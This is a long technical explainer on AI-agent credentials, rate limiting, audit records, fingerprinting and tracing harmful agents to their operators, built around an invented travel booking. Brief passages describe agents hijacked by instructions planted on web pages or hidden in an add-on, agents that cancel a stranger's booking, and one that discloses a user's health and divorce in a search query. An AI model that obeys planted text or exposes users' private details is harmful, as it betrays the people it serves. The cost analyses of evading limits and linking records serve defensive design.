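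Mozilla's proposal, Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), has two kinds of organisation. An Anchor endorses users or agents it has a relationship with. A Moderator controls access to one or more sites, and issues a credential with a hidden balance in exchange for an endorsement from an Anchor it trusts. In the invented booking, the issuer would be an Anchor and the airline would be its own Moderator.

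The technical design came out of a workshop at Cloudflare's London office in May 2026. Schlesinger (2026), a Google engineer who took part, reported that the group's priority was to spare users repeated checks, and that the group considered AI agents in browsers to be covered. *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) then set out the roles and privacy requirements. Even if an Anchor and a Moderator collude, they shouldn't be able to connect an endorsement to the visit where the agent used it. The Moderator also shouldn't learn which of its trusted Anchors gave the endorsement. Both guarantees must hold even against a future quantum computer.

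*MoLE Protocols* (Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier, 2026) offers two ways to build an endorsement. In the first, the Anchor blindly signs a nullifier, and the agent later proves that the signature is valid under one of the keys the Moderator accepts, without revealing which one. Each of these endorsements works only once, so an agent that visits 20 airlines needs 20 of them.

The second uses Longfellow, the proof system that works with ordinary signatures. The agent keeps one credential from the Anchor and computes a nullifier from a secret in that credential and the current period, called an epoch. Rescorla and Barnes noticed that the nullifier doesn't appear to depend on the Moderator. If so, two airlines where an agent redeemed its credential in the same epoch would see the same nullifier and could match their records. Rescorla and Barnes's own design, Anonymous Bot Authentication, includes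 the Moderator's domain name in the calculation, so the agent gets one endorsement per site per epoch from a single credential.

Anonymous Bot Authentication applies the MoLE roles to crawlers and other automated clients. A bot first registers with an Anchor, which might require proof that its operator is a registered company, holds a domain name or has paid $100. It then uses a Longfellow proof once at each site to obtain an ACT credential, which it presents with each request. Sending a 300 kB Longfellow proof with each of 100 requests would take 30 MB, whereas one such proof followed by 100 ACT presentations takes about 0.5 MB.

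The two proposals differ on whether a site should see the Anchor's name. Rescorla and Barnes let the site see it by default and make hiding it optional. Mozilla considers any leak of the Anchor's identity unacceptable, because its Anchors include websites that people visit in their private lives. Each position is reasonable for its own case, since hiding an Anchor matters only if its name reveals something about the user.

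When the Anchor is hidden, a Moderator can't tell Anchors apart, so it has to give every new agent the same starting balance, in practice the one it would give to the weakest Anchor's clients. Agents can earn more access later. Mozilla also suggests that each agent send an encrypted record of its Anchor. Several servers would add up these records to get an abuse rate for each Anchor without revealing any single record. This system would have to stop bad agents from naming a rival's Anchor, and the MoLE architecture so far has only a placeholder for it.

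In June 2026, Cloudflare announced that Firefox, Chrome and Edge had committed to developing PACT and submitting it for standardisation. Despite this strong backing, the design is far from finished. The July 2026 drafts of MoLE and Anonymous Bot Authentication are individual submissions that lapse in January 2027 unless their authors renew them. The IETF set up the MoLE mailing list for discussion, without a working group. Schlesinger and colleagues haven't settled how often keys should change, or exactly how ACT's charges and refunds should carry a Moderator's decisions. For now, Privacy Pass is the only finished standard a designer can use.

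### An agent loses its standing

Suppose the airline gives every newly admitted agent 100 credits. Each request uses 10 credits, and the airline returns 9 if the request looks normal. An ordinary agent can therefore make 91 requests before it has too few credits for another.

The travel agent makes 30 normal searches and has 70 credits left. Then a bug makes it repeat one search several times a second. The repeated requests arrive over one connection, so the airline notices the pattern and stops returning credits. After seven more requests, the agent's balance is zero. It can no longer prove that it has 10 credits, and the airline turns it away.

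The airline knows that somebody sent a burst of identical searches. It doesn't know who operates the agent or whose trip the agent was planning. It also can't tell from the credentials that the same agent made the 30 earlier searches, so it can't put this agent on a deny list or audit its conduct over a month.

Who gets locked out depends on whose credential the agent used. If it used the credential in the user's own browser, the airline's site may block the user too. Schlesinger and colleagues intend users to bear the consequences of their agents' actions, and note that a site can't tell from the credential whether the user or the agent sent a request. Alternatively, agents could have their own Anchors, so that a faulty agent doesn't lock out its user.

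The travel company's agent serves thousands of customers. If they all shared one balance, a single bad errand could use it up for everyone. The company could instead act as an Anchor and endorse each customer's account separately, so that only the account responsible would lose access. But airlines would have to trust the company to limit its endorsements, and it has a motive to endorse too freely because it profits from bookings.

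A user may also lose standing unfairly, for example if somebody hijacked the agent with instructions planted on a web page. The user can't easily appeal, because the airline has nothing that connects the seven bad requests to the person complaining. The travel company's log of the agent's requests might be the only evidence.

The penalty ends with the epoch, when the agent can redeem a new endorsement and start again with 100 credits. A longer epoch would make the penalty last longer, but the airline would have to store more spent nullifiers. A shorter epoch would shorten the penalty and would also reduce privacy by splitting agents into smaller groups.

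A Moderator that serves many sites can apply a penalty across all of them. If all 20 airlines shared one, the burst of searches would shut the agent out of all 20, and good conduct at one airline would improve its access to the others. Websites can already do this with a shared account system, as Mozilla points out. Each site could still choose its Moderator, but a Moderator that sees more traffic can judge conduct better, so sites will tend to choose the biggest ones, and users would find it hard to escape a wrong decision by one of those.

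### What it costs to get around the limit

If a site allows each credential 100 requests an hour, an attacker who wants to make 50,000 requests an hour needs 500 credentials. At $20 each to register, they cost $10,000. Small changes to the system have a large effect on that cost.

| Change to the system | Registrations needed | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500 | $10,000 |
| The site also accepts an Anchor that charges $1 | 500 | $500 |
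| Each registration brings 22 endorsements, all usable at one site | 23 | $460 |
| Both | 23 | $23 |
| The site cuts off each credential after 20 bad requests | 2,500 for every hour of the attack | $50,000 an hour |

The second row shows why one lax Anchor can undo the work of the others, since an attacker goes to whichever Anchor is easiest to get an endorsement from. The third row concerns the one-time endorsements in MoLE. An honest travel agent needs 22 of them to visit 22 sites, but an attacker could redeem all 22 at the same airline, which would see 22 apparently different newcomers. Schlesinger and colleagues express the problem as X·E, where X is the number of requests an attacker can make before losing a credential and E is the number of endorsements it holds. The site-specific nullifier that Rescorla and Barnes propose avoids this because each site would accept only one endorsement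 per registration.

The last row suggests that catching abuse quickly matters more than the registration fee. If the 500 credentials last for a 30-day month and the site never cuts them off, the attacker gets 36 million requests for $10,000, or about 36 for a cent. If the site stops each credential after 20 requests, and each registration gets only one endorsement, the price rises to a dollar per request. If the Anchor renews the endorsement every day for a month, the price falls to about three cents, still more than 100 times the price without detection.

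The same 500 registrations may work at many sites. If each of the 20 airlines had its own Moderator, the attacker could send 50,000 requests an hour to each airline, a million in all. A shared Moderator would limit the attacker to 50,000 an hour across all the airlines.

Two operators can also collude, as Rescorla and Barnes warn. Suppose one operator's agent visits only the first ten airlines and another's visits only the other ten. If the operators lend each other their credentials, each agent can make 200 requests an hour at every airline it visits. No airline can detect this. Keeping the key in hardware that only one agent can use would make lending harder, though the agent with the hardware could still relay requests for the other.

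A fee excludes legitimate users as well as attackers. An established travel company won't notice $20, but someone who runs one agent at home for two bookings a year might. Sites should therefore keep another way to get access. Mozilla expects visitors without an endorsement to solve a CAPTCHA or create an account, as they do now. Schlesinger and colleagues recommend that clients randomly ignore some optional requests for a credential, so that sites have to keep supporting visitors who don't have one.

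### Scarcity from being a person

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig, Jain and colleagues, 2024) proposes a scarce credential that people can't directly buy. An issuer gives each person at most one, after checking that they are real and don't already have one. The holder can then show a website that they are a person without revealing which person, and uses a different pseudonym at each site. The paper also proposes that a holder could use the credential to show that a real person is behind an AI agent.

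An issuer of these credentials could serve as an Anchor. One person who ran 40 agents would still have only one allowance, and the attacker with 50,000 requests an hour would need 500 people. The attack would still be possible, because some people would rent out their credentials. If they charged $5 each, the 500 would cost $2,500, less than the registrations at $20. Expiry dates and repeated checks on the holder would limit this trade, but they would also make more work for honest people.

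If a site accepts several issuers, a person may hold a credential from each issuer that will accept them. A single issuer would better enforce a limit of one credential per person, but it could exclude anyone it rejected from much of the web. Any issuer also needs strong evidence that an applicant is unique, such as an identity document or a biometric scan, which some people can't or won't provide.

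Personhood credentials seem a poor fit for the travel company, which isn't a person and may have good reasons to run hundreds of agents. They are better suited to agents that people run for themselves, provided the site accepts other evidence too.

### Ways to single out an agent

The cryptography hides an agent only among others that use the same keys and settings. A dishonest site or Anchor can exploit this by using different keys or settings for different agents. Rescorla and Barnes describe a site that acts as its own Anchor and uses a separate signing key for each client.

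The list of accepted Anchors can reveal almost as much. Suppose an airline trusts eight Anchors and wants to know which one endorsed a particular agent. It could ask for an endorsement from one of the first four, then from one of two, then from a specific Anchor. It would find the Anchor in three steps by watching which requests the agent could answer. An airline could also make its list look more private by adding Anchors that don't exist. If seven of the eight are fake, the list provides no more privacy than a list of one.

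To prevent this, every agent should see the same keys and the same list, in the same order. Schlesinger and colleagues suggest comparing them through public logs or independent mirrors, and clients could refuse to use a credential until enough others hold one like it. An agent's platform would have to build in these checks. Someone also has to confirm that the listed Anchors are real and have many clients, a problem the drafts leave unsolved.

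Timing can give an agent away even when the settings are honest. If an agent arrives without a credential, redeems an endorsement and presents its new credential a second later, the airline can guess that the endorsement and the credential belong to the same agent. If the agent had to fetch the endorsement first, the Anchor and the airline could compare times, and the Anchor may well know the agent's operator. The travel agent should therefore collect endorsements on a fixed schedule, like its daily batches, and wait a while before using a new credential.

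A subtler attack relies on an agent being unable to spend an ACT credential twice. The airline accepts a credential in one session, delays issuing its replacement, and asks for a credential in several other sessions. If an agent suddenly can't provide one, it is probably the agent waiting for the replacement. Schlesinger and colleagues want clients to avoid offering the same credential in overlapping sessions.

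### Complaints that arrive late

With ACT, the airline decides how many credits to return when it answers a request. That works for a burst of searches, which the airline can spot at once. It works badly if the travel agent reserves seats and never pays, because the airline finds out hours later, after the agent has its new credential. The airline can't lower the balance afterward because it doesn't know which agent to deduct credits from.

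Researchers worked on this problem long before AI agents. Wikipedia often blocked edits through Tor because it couldn't block one vandal without blocking every Tor user. In *Nymble* (2007), Johnson, Kapadia, Tsang and colleagues proposed a system in which two separate organisations issue each user a series of tickets. After a complaint, one of them gives the website a value that lets it recognise the offender's tickets for the rest of the day, while earlier visits stay unlinkable. The system's weakness is that the two organisations could together identify any user.

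*Blacklistable Anonymous Credentials* (Tsang, Au, Kapadia and colleagues, 2007) removed the need for trusted organisations. Each visit leaves a ticket that depends on the visitor's secret. To block somebody, the site adds the ticket from the bad visit to a public list, and every later visitor must prove that their secret didn't produce any ticket on it. The site never learns whom it has blocked. But the proof grows with the list, so if a site had blocked 10,000 visits, every honest visitor would have to provide 10,000 small proofs.

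*zk-promises* (2024), by Shih, Rosenberg, Kailad and colleagues, handles late complaints more flexibly. In the invented example, the agent would give the airline a one-time value, called a callback, with each seat reservation. If nobody paid, the airline would post the callback on a public list with an instruction such as "subtract 20 credits". Before its next visit, the agent would have to prove that it had checked the list recently, say within the past day, and applied every instruction meant for it.

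Callbacks give a site most of what it would want from an ordinary account, including bans and reputations that rise and fall, without revealing who holds the account. They need heavier proofs than ACT, a public list that everyone can rely on, and agents that keep checking that list. They can't compensate the stranger whose hotel reservation the agent cancelled. They seem worth the trouble for forums and marketplaces, where other people often report abuse days later, but a deposit would be simpler for unpaid seats.

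## Recording what agents do without building profiles

If the travel agent cancels a stranger's hotel reservation by mistake, the stranger might not find out until they reach the front desk two weeks later. A spent token or a reduced credit balance won't help them, because neither shows what the agent did. They need a record of the cancellation. But nobody can tell in advance which actions will cause harm, so a system that records the cancellation will probably also record thousands of harmless searches and bookings. Together, those records form a detailed profile of the people the agent works for.

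### Who could keep the records

| Who keeps them | What it sees anyway | What its records can show | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relying party (the hotel) | Every request on its own site | What the agent asked the site to do | It doesn't know what the user wanted |
| Operator (the travel company) | The customer's account and instructions | What the customer authorised | It has a motive to alter or delete them |
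| Platform | The instructions and the agent's actions on every site | How one errand unfolded across sites | One breach exposes whole errands |
| Outside auditor | Only what the others send | Which of two conflicting accounts is right | It creates one more collection of data |
| Issuer | The operator's legal identity | Nothing that the others can't show | It would hold names and actions together |

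The hotel's records are the natural starting point because keeping them doesn't expose the agent's activity to anyone new. The issuer is the worst place to keep records for privacy because it already knows who operates each agent. If 40,000 agents each made 200 calls a day and the issuer kept a record of each call for 90 days, it would hold 720 million records alongside the operators' legal names. A thief, or someone with a court order, could then get both from a single organisation.

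The platform is best placed to catch a fault early. If a bug makes the agent cancel reservations at five hotels, each hotel sees one cancellation, while the platform can see all five and stop the agent. But the platform also sees the flight, the medicine and the interview, so the records it keeps matter a great deal for privacy.

A platform may not need to keep many records of what an agent does. Monitoring software could check each action as it happens, hold the last 24 hours in a buffer that overwrites itself, and save only the actions around an alert. Suppose one action in 1,000 sets off an alert, and the platform saves that action and the ten on either side. An agent that takes 200 actions a day would leave 378 saved records after 90 days, instead of 18,000.

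This has two drawbacks. Alerts pick out unusual behaviour, so a traveller who always asks for a refrigerator might end up with more errands on file than other people. The buffer will also have overwritten the cancellation long before the stranger reaches the hotel. Live monitoring is good for stopping a faulty agent, but resolving late complaints requires a lasting record.

### The accountability surface

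*Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Chinese identity system and uses the term "accountability surface" for the set of actions that leave a verified, lasting record tied to an agent's identity. The main design choice is whether to keep no such records, or one per session, per call or per message.

Suppose the travel agent makes 200 calls a day to one airline, in ten sessions of 20 calls, and sends three messages per call. The airline keeps its records for 90 days and the agent always uses the same identifier there.

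| One record per | Linked records after 90 days | What a record proves | What the records reveal together |
|---|---|---|---|
| (No records) | 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| Session | 900 | This agent was connected at the time | When and how often the agent works |
| Call | 18,000 | This agent made this particular request | Every search and booking, in order |
| Message | 54,000 | This agent sent these exact words | Any reasons it gave for its requests |

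Recording individual calls instead of sessions adds the most useful evidence. A session record shows that the agent was connected when a reservation disappeared, but its operator could still argue that the agent made one of the other 19 calls in the session and not this one. A call record rules out that argument. Keeping the signed message adds less evidence, since disputes about exact wording are probably rarer than disputes about whether something happened, and it also preserves whatever the agent disclosed.

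The surface an agent uses also affects how quickly revocation takes effect. If the agent proves that its credential is still valid on every call, a service can reject it on the first call after the issuer revokes the credential. If the agent proves this only once per session, it can keep acting until the session ends.

He and colleagues chose to keep one record per call for services that require accountability, and to let other services accept calls without any. They call the result a "distributed, subpoenable metadata corpus". Each agent in their system has the same public identifier everywhere, so services can pool their records of it. If each of the 22 sites in the invented booking held 18,000 records, the pooled file would have 396,000. The file wouldn't contain a name, but He and colleagues acknowledge that when an agent books one household's appointments, the content alone reveals whom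 it works for.

How long an identifier lasts matters as much as the number of records. With one identifier for 90 days, the airline can link any two of its 18,000 records, which makes about 162 million pairs. If the agent uses a new credential each day, as it would with daily batches, the airline has 90 separate groups of 200 records and can link only about 1.8 million pairs. Each record is still equally good evidence of a single call, but the airline can no longer spot a pattern that builds up over weeks.

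The surface can also vary by action. If 190 of the 200 daily calls are searches, the airline could record only the ten that book, change or cancel something. After 90 days it would have 900 records, as many as with one per session, and each would prove a specific transaction. Even if it kept them for the six months suggested earlier for proof of a sale, it would have only about 1,800. This seems the best setting for the invented airline, because a rate limit can deal with excessive searches without a lasting record.

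Records kept under any of these settings can still point to the wrong piece of software. In the Chinese system, helper agents that share their parent's connection also share its key, so a record identifies the group but not the member that acted. An agent can also cause harm through channels that leave no verified record, such as a telephone call to the front desk, and investigators would then need ordinary evidence.

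### Audit records that follow an errand

One site's records may not be enough when several agents handle an errand. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that nobody can cancel. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents made the mistake or whom to ask for a refund.

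Their draft proposes that each participant record its own part, using four kinds of record. In the case of the cancelled reservation, these might contain:

- **Interaction record:** the customer's instruction to the agent, and any approval the customer gave later.
- **Delegation record:** the authority that the travel agent passed to a helper agent, with its limits and expiry time.
- **Authorization transition record:** a change in what the agent may do, such as the customer allowing it to cancel bookings as well as make them.
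- **Action record:** the cancellation, as the hotel's server received it.

All the records of one errand share a trace identifier, and each can point to the event that led to it. An auditor can follow these links from the cancellation back to the customer's instruction. The records also include a delegation chain, which lists everyone who passed on authority, from the user to the last agent. Nobody may remove or reorder earlier entries.

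The draft adds two optional kinds of proof. Attestation is evidence about the software and configuration that produced a record, and could show that the travel company's approved logging program was running. A transparency log is a public or shared list whose keeper can only add entries. When somebody registers a record, the log returns a signed receipt, after which nobody can plausibly deny that the record existed or change its contents.

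Neither proof guarantees that a record is true. An approved program can work correctly and still log false information, and a receipt for a false record proves only that the record existed when the receipt was issued. The draft therefore relies on comparing accounts from different parties. Kühlewind and Birkholz want the organisation that stores an agent's records to be independent of the agent, because an agent's own log can't settle a dispute with an outsider. They acknowledge that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or if all the parties collude.

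Everyone who receives the links an auditor follows can follow them too, which creates a privacy problem. In one of the draft's examples, an agent sends a calendar service an access token whose delegation chain lists "user-123" and "agent-42". The calendar service may need the user ID to change the right diary, but if the travel agent sent a similar token to 20 airlines, all 20 would learn which user it was working for. Even without the user ID, a shared trace identifier would let the airline and the hotel match their records.

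Kühlewind and Birkholz themselves warn that the trace identifier reveals the rough size of an errand, that the chain reveals who took part earlier, and that companies already use similar tracing data for "account profiling". They suggest using pairwise identifiers, encrypting identifiers so that only a chosen auditor can read them, or replacing the chain with an opaque label when it leaves an organisation. The originating organisation would keep the table linking the label to the chain.

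These are good remedies, but the draft leaves most of them to later specifications, so a designer who adopted the sample formats unchanged would enable tracking without the protections against it. For the invented booking, the opaque label seems the best default, because after a complaint an auditor can still rebuild the chain by asking each organisation for its part.

It is uncertain whether the IETF will standardise any of this. In May 2026, Kühlewind requested a meeting to form a working group, with Birkholz and Pam Dingle of Microsoft as fellow proponents (*Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, 2026). Thomas Fossati commented on an IETF mailing list that the plan overlapped considerably with the work of existing groups, including those on authorisation and software identity (*New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*, 2026). The IETF declined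 the request on 6 July, and the proposal's public history gives no reason. The two authors published a new version of the architecture in September, but it is an individual draft with no formal standing.

### Sealed records

Kühlewind and Birkholz also want later specifications to allow a log entry that contains only a hash of a conversation, while somebody else keeps the text. This makes it possible to record an action in detail without showing the details to anyone until there is a dispute. In the invented example, it could work like this:

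1. Before its agent cancels a reservation, the travel company writes a record m containing the reservation number, the time and the customer's instruction. It picks a random salt s and computes a commitment, c = SHA-256(s, m).
2. The agent sends c to the hotel with the cancellation. The hotel stores c next to its own record of the request and returns a signed receipt.
3. The travel company keeps m and s.
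4. If the stranger complains, the travel company hands m and s to whoever is investigating. They compute the hash again and compare it with the hotel's copy of c.

As in SD-JWT credentials, the salt protects the hidden text against guessing. If the company gives each part of the record its own salt, it can reveal the instruction to cancel without revealing the reason for the trip.

The hotel's copy of c would be enough if both companies kept honest records. Registering c in a transparency log protects against the hotel losing or altering its copy, but it also leaks information. A log entry normally carries the signature of whoever registered it, so the hotel could look up c and learn the travel company's name. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that the time of the entry also shows when the agent was active, even when the entry contains only a hash.

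A daily summary would avoid most of this. The travel company arranges the day's 200 hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. It registers only the final hash. To prove later that a particular c was among the 200, it needs to supply only eight other hashes, or 256 bytes. The log shows that the company was active that day but not which hotels its agent visited. But the company can still change a record until the evening, unless the hotel already has c.

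If the travel company deletes m or s, nobody can recover the record from its hash. The hotel can still prove from its own records that an agent cancelled the reservation, which supports the stranger's claim. But the deletion destroys the evidence of whether the customer asked for the cancellation or the agent misunderstood.

The rules could discourage deletion by treating a missing record as evidence against the operator. If the company couldn't open a record within the retention period, it would be liable as if the agent had acted without permission. That seems fair to a travel company, which can afford backups, but harsh on someone who runs an agent at home and has a disk failure. A home operator could instead encrypt the record with an auditor's public key and leave the encrypted copy with the hotel. This would keep the hotel from reading the record and the operator from deleting it, but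 anyone who stole the auditor's private key could open every record stored this way.

Random checks would catch careless operators. If an operator had lost 5% of its records, an auditor who asked it to open 60 at random would find at least one missing about 95% of the time. But if the operator had deleted only one incriminating record out of 18,000, the same check would detect the deletion about once in 300 tries. The checks also show the auditor the details of innocent people's trips, unless the operator reveals only a harmless part of each record.

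An operator might also create no record, or a false one. The hotel can prevent the first by refusing any cancellation that arrives without a commitment. It can't detect a false record, but a dishonest operator would have to invent one before knowing whether anyone would complain. Requiring the customer to sign the instruction would make the record harder to falsify.

When the retention period ends, the operator should delete m and s. The hashes remain in the log but no longer reveal anything useful. This is an important advantage of sealed records, because nobody can delete an entry from an append-only log.

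### What behaviour reveals without a credential

These measures control only the records that the identity system creates. The airline's web server may log the agent's network address, browser settings and every click, and an internet provider can watch the agent's traffic. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that such traces could undo much of the privacy that unlinkable credentials provide.

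Jeong and colleagues inferred users' traits from the domains that research agents visited for them, and found that the profiles improved quickly over time. They used 50 synthetic people with 32 traits each, gave an agent three to five queries per person in each of seven sessions, and tested their attack on 35 of the people. They could infer six to ten traits of most people well after three sessions, and 12 to 14 after seven.

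Some traits were much easier to infer than others. On a scale from 0 to 1, guesses about health insurance scored 0.98 and guesses about employment status scored 0.88, while behavioural traits averaged 0.46. Real people might reveal less, because the researchers had a language model write each person's queries around five chosen traits. Still, the effect of extra sessions is a good reason to keep logs briefly and change identifiers often, since both limit how many sessions anyone can link.

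The study found mixed results for defences. Running decoy queries for an invented person with different traits lowered the median score for occupational traits by 24%, but did not change the score for behavioural traits. Visiting fewer websites looks more promising. When the researchers cut the number of visible domains to a tenth, their score for recovering the purpose of a query fell from 0.77 to 0.61, while the quality of the agent's reports barely changed.

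An observer can also learn from traffic between a user and a hosted agent, even though encryption hides the content. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises several such attacks. In one, researchers reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53% from the lengths of the encrypted pieces in which they were streamed. According to *SkillWatermark* (2026), several providers have since defeated that attack by padding their traffic or sending words in groups. But the paper presents a different attack, in which hidden prompts in an add-on make the agent's traffic follow patterns that an observer can decode.

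*Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) identified which agent a person was using. The researchers sent each agent prompts that triggered its main functions, recorded the encrypted traffic and trained a classifier on it, which reached an F1 score of 0.866, where 1 means no missed cases and no false alarms. They then estimated which personal attributes go with which agents. For example, someone who regularly uses an agent for managing diabetes probably has diabetes or cares for a person who does.

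*ANT* (2026) proposes using the same kind of inference for oversight. It offers a dataset for inferring an agent's task from encrypted traffic, so that an organisation can govern its employees' agents without inspecting the content. But an employer who can infer the task has learned much of what the encryption was meant to hide. *Detecting Shadow AI* adds practical objections, including that the method needs trained models for each agent and provider, gives only a probable answer, and can't show which user or program was responsible. An employer would do better to log which program on a work computer opened which connection.

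Websites can observe more than a network can. In *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) built a test site where seven browsing agents and 56 students booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum. Each agent made 1,000 attempts. A classifier that used only browser settings told the agents apart with an F1 score of about 0.8, but one that used typing, scrolling and mouse movements scored above 0.99. One obvious difference was that ChatGPT's agent pasted text with the Windows keyboard shortcut even when its browser reported running on a Mac.

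In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined clicks and mouse movements with the timing and format of network requests. On their own test site, they distinguished six agents from one another, from people and from older crawlers with 100% accuracy. The F1 score was already above 0.6 after three requests.

An observer can even identify the language model inside an agent from the order and timing of the agent's actions. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) ran 14 models through the same browsing software on Wikipedia and Amazon, and trained a classifier to tell them apart. Its F1 score was 96% for the most recognisable model on one set of tasks and 45% for the least recognisable on another, compared with 7% for guessing. When the researchers changed the browsing software, a classifier trained only on the old software did little better than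 chance, but training it on both mostly fixed this.

These results are partly good news for accountability because they suggest websites could get better at noticing agents that hide in ordinary browser sessions. Wang and colleagues' classifier detected all seven agents, whereas Cloudflare's bot detection caught only one. But these were controlled tests with a few known agents, and Lugoloobi and colleagues found that recognising a model was much harder when a classifier had not been trained on it.

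These clues would add to what the invented travel agent's credential reveals. If the 400 top-level agents were spread evenly over seven products, recognising the product would narrow the group to about 57. Recognising one of 14 models as well would leave about four. Real groups would be less even and the classifiers make mistakes, but many agents could lose more privacy this way than by showing their region.

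Adding random delays didn't help for long in Lugoloobi and colleagues' tests, because a classifier retrained on delayed sessions recovered most of its accuracy. Making agents alike would probably work better. A platform could run all its customers' agents through the same browser, with the same settings and the same way of typing, so that recognising the software would reveal only the platform.

None of the three website experiments tried to recognise an agent's user. But people's own browsing is highly distinctive. Kang and colleagues cite a study of 150,000 people in which a person lost 78 to 85% of their anonymity within the first minute of a new browsing session. An agent that works for one person and returns to that person's favourite sites would probably reproduce part of their browsing pattern.

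Written text can identify people directly. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of the forum Hacker News whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and asked an AI agent with web search to find the person. The agent named 226 users correctly and 25 incorrectly, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile.

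Those users had never tried to hide, and Lermen and colleagues say the profiles were much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A harder test used interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. The agent appeared to identify nine of the 33 scientists it tried to name, although the researchers could check those matches only by hand. None of these tests used an agent's audit log, but a log that stores users' instructions in full contains much the same kind of text. Removing the user's name from such a log isn't enough to hide who they are, which is another reason to seal it.

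The most obvious leak occurs when an agent states private information outright, so no classifier is needed to infer it. In an example from Roh and colleagues, a user wants glucose test strips and has mentioned a divorce elsewhere, and the agent types "glucose test strips for recently divorced women" into a shop's search box. The travel agent could similarly tell the hotel that its guest needs a refrigerator for medicine before a job interview. If the hotel keeps one record per message, it has a signed copy of that sentence. A filter could check outgoing text for the user's known details, but it would miss indirect hints, such as a search for products for single mothers. The hotel should therefore record that the guest asked for a refrigerator and discard the explanation.

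### Testing whether the records can be linked

An auditor can measure all this by running errands whose correct answers it already knows. For example, it could set up 40 test agents with 40 invented users. All the agents should have the same trust level and software, because otherwise the auditor might only be measuring how easy it is to tell products apart.

To see whether one site can link two sessions, each agent visits the airline on a Monday and again on a Thursday, using a new credential each time. The auditor removes the labels identifying each agent and asks an analyst to pair the sessions. Random guessing would get one of the 40 pairs right on average. If the analyst gets 30 right, the auditor can repeat the test with one field removed at a time, such as the network address or the browser settings, to find out which field makes the sessions linkable. The test should cover everything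 the airline keeps, including its web server logs and fraud software. The analyst should also use a language model, since a real attacker would. At the prices Lermen and colleagues paid, that would cost no more than $160.

In the test for two parties, each agent searches for a flight at the airline and a room at the hotel, and the auditor combines the two companies' logs. The auditor first looks for any unusual value that appears in both, such as a trace identifier, a key, a hash or an email address. Even one such match is a design fault. The auditor then tries to match the errands by content, using the town, the dates and any special requests. Some of these matches are unavoidable, but the auditor can check whether rounding or deleting a detail would reduce them. Completed bookings need a separate test because the airline and the hotel both need the traveller's name. The auditor should check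 that each company keeps the name in its booking system and out of its audit records.

To test timing, the auditor keeps only the visit times from the two logs. Suppose 600 other certified agents visit the hotel each day, spread evenly over 24 hours. If the travel agent always contacts the hotel within a minute of leaving the airline, then about two-thirds of the time no other agent will visit in that minute, and the analyst can match the two visits from their times alone. If the agent waits for a random time of up to two hours, about 50 other visits will fall in the same period. The user could lose a room on a busy night because of the delay, so the agent might wait during searches but not once the user has decided to book.

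## Tracing a harmful agent to its operator

Suppose a travel company's agent cancels a stranger's hotel reservation. The hotel can confirm only that some certified agent cancelled it. To get money from the company, the stranger needs proof that the company's agent sent the cancellation and that the company is responsible for that agent. He et al. treat these as two links, from action to agent and from agent to operator, which a court then combines to connect the action to the operator.

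### Evidence for the two links

For the first link, the hotel's record should contain the cancellation, its time, the proof the agent showed and the agent's signature on the request. That signature is easy to leave out because checking a credential only requires the agent to sign a random number, which proves nothing about the request. Investigators also need to know whether the credential was valid at the time, so the issuer should archive its old status lists.

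The second link depends on the issuer's enrolment file. The file should show who the company is, which key belongs to its agent, and from what date. The date is needed because a company can sell an agent to another operator. The file should also contain a signed statement from the company accepting responsibility for the agent. Ramil and colleagues list owners who deny responsibility among the threats to an identity system, and a signed statement makes denial much harder.

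The type of credential determines whether anyone can trace the hotel's record to that file. With salted-hash credentials issued in daily batches, the issuer can look up which agent received the credential, although it would need a table of about 180 million rows to cover six months. With a BBS or Longfellow proof, nobody can tell which agent sent the cancellation, even with a court order. To make cancellations traceable, a designer has to build a recoverable identity into the proof before the agent sends it.

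### Does only attribution have legal force?

He et al. compare four ways to hold agents to account: making their actions visible, giving them reputations, preventing harmful actions, and attributing actions to a specific legal person. They argue that for acts with legal consequences, such as fraud or breach of contract, only attribution has legal force. Someone could observe everything an anonymous agent does and still have nobody to sue. A bad reputation may warn others but doesn't compensate the victim, and no preventive system stops every harmful action.

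This argument holds for lawsuits against operators, since a court can't make an unknown party pay, but it is less convincing for legal remedies in general. The hotel accepted a cancellation of the stranger's reservation without checking with the stranger, who may therefore have a good claim against the hotel. That claim doesn't require anyone to identify the agent. The hotel would want to recover its loss from the travel company, but it could have protected itself by asking for a deposit.

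Identifying an agent's operator may also not be enough, because the law may not make the operator liable or the operator may have no money to pay damages. Chan and colleagues point out that responsibility can also be divided among the employee who used an agent, the managers who reviewed its actions and the company that employs them.

He et al. concede that hiding operators weakens the other three approaches. A site that bans one agent can't tell when its operator comes back with another, and an operator's agents don't build up a shared reputation. Hidden credit balances partly solve these problems without identifying anyone. But a designer who hides operators still depends more heavily on being able to trace them, so the tracing method has to be reliable.

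### Ways to recover a hidden identity

The simplest method is a registry that can be opened only by court order. Chan and colleagues compare it to the registries that link licence plates to drivers.

1. At enrolment, the registry stores the agent's label next to the travel company's name.
2. The hotel stores the label with the cancellation.
3. A court considers the stranger's complaint and orders the registry to look up the label.

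This is easy to build, but nothing technical stops the registry's staff from looking up any label whenever they like. The hotel must also see a label, which could let it link the agent's visits.

Identity escrow, which Kilian and Petrank introduced in 1998, removes the visible label. The agent gives the hotel an encrypted identity, along with proof that a designated third party, here called the trustee, could decrypt it. The trustee does nothing until somebody complains. One way to build this uses the same elliptic-curve arithmetic and notation as BBS signatures:

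1. The trustee picks a private number z, called the opening key, and publishes Z = z·G.
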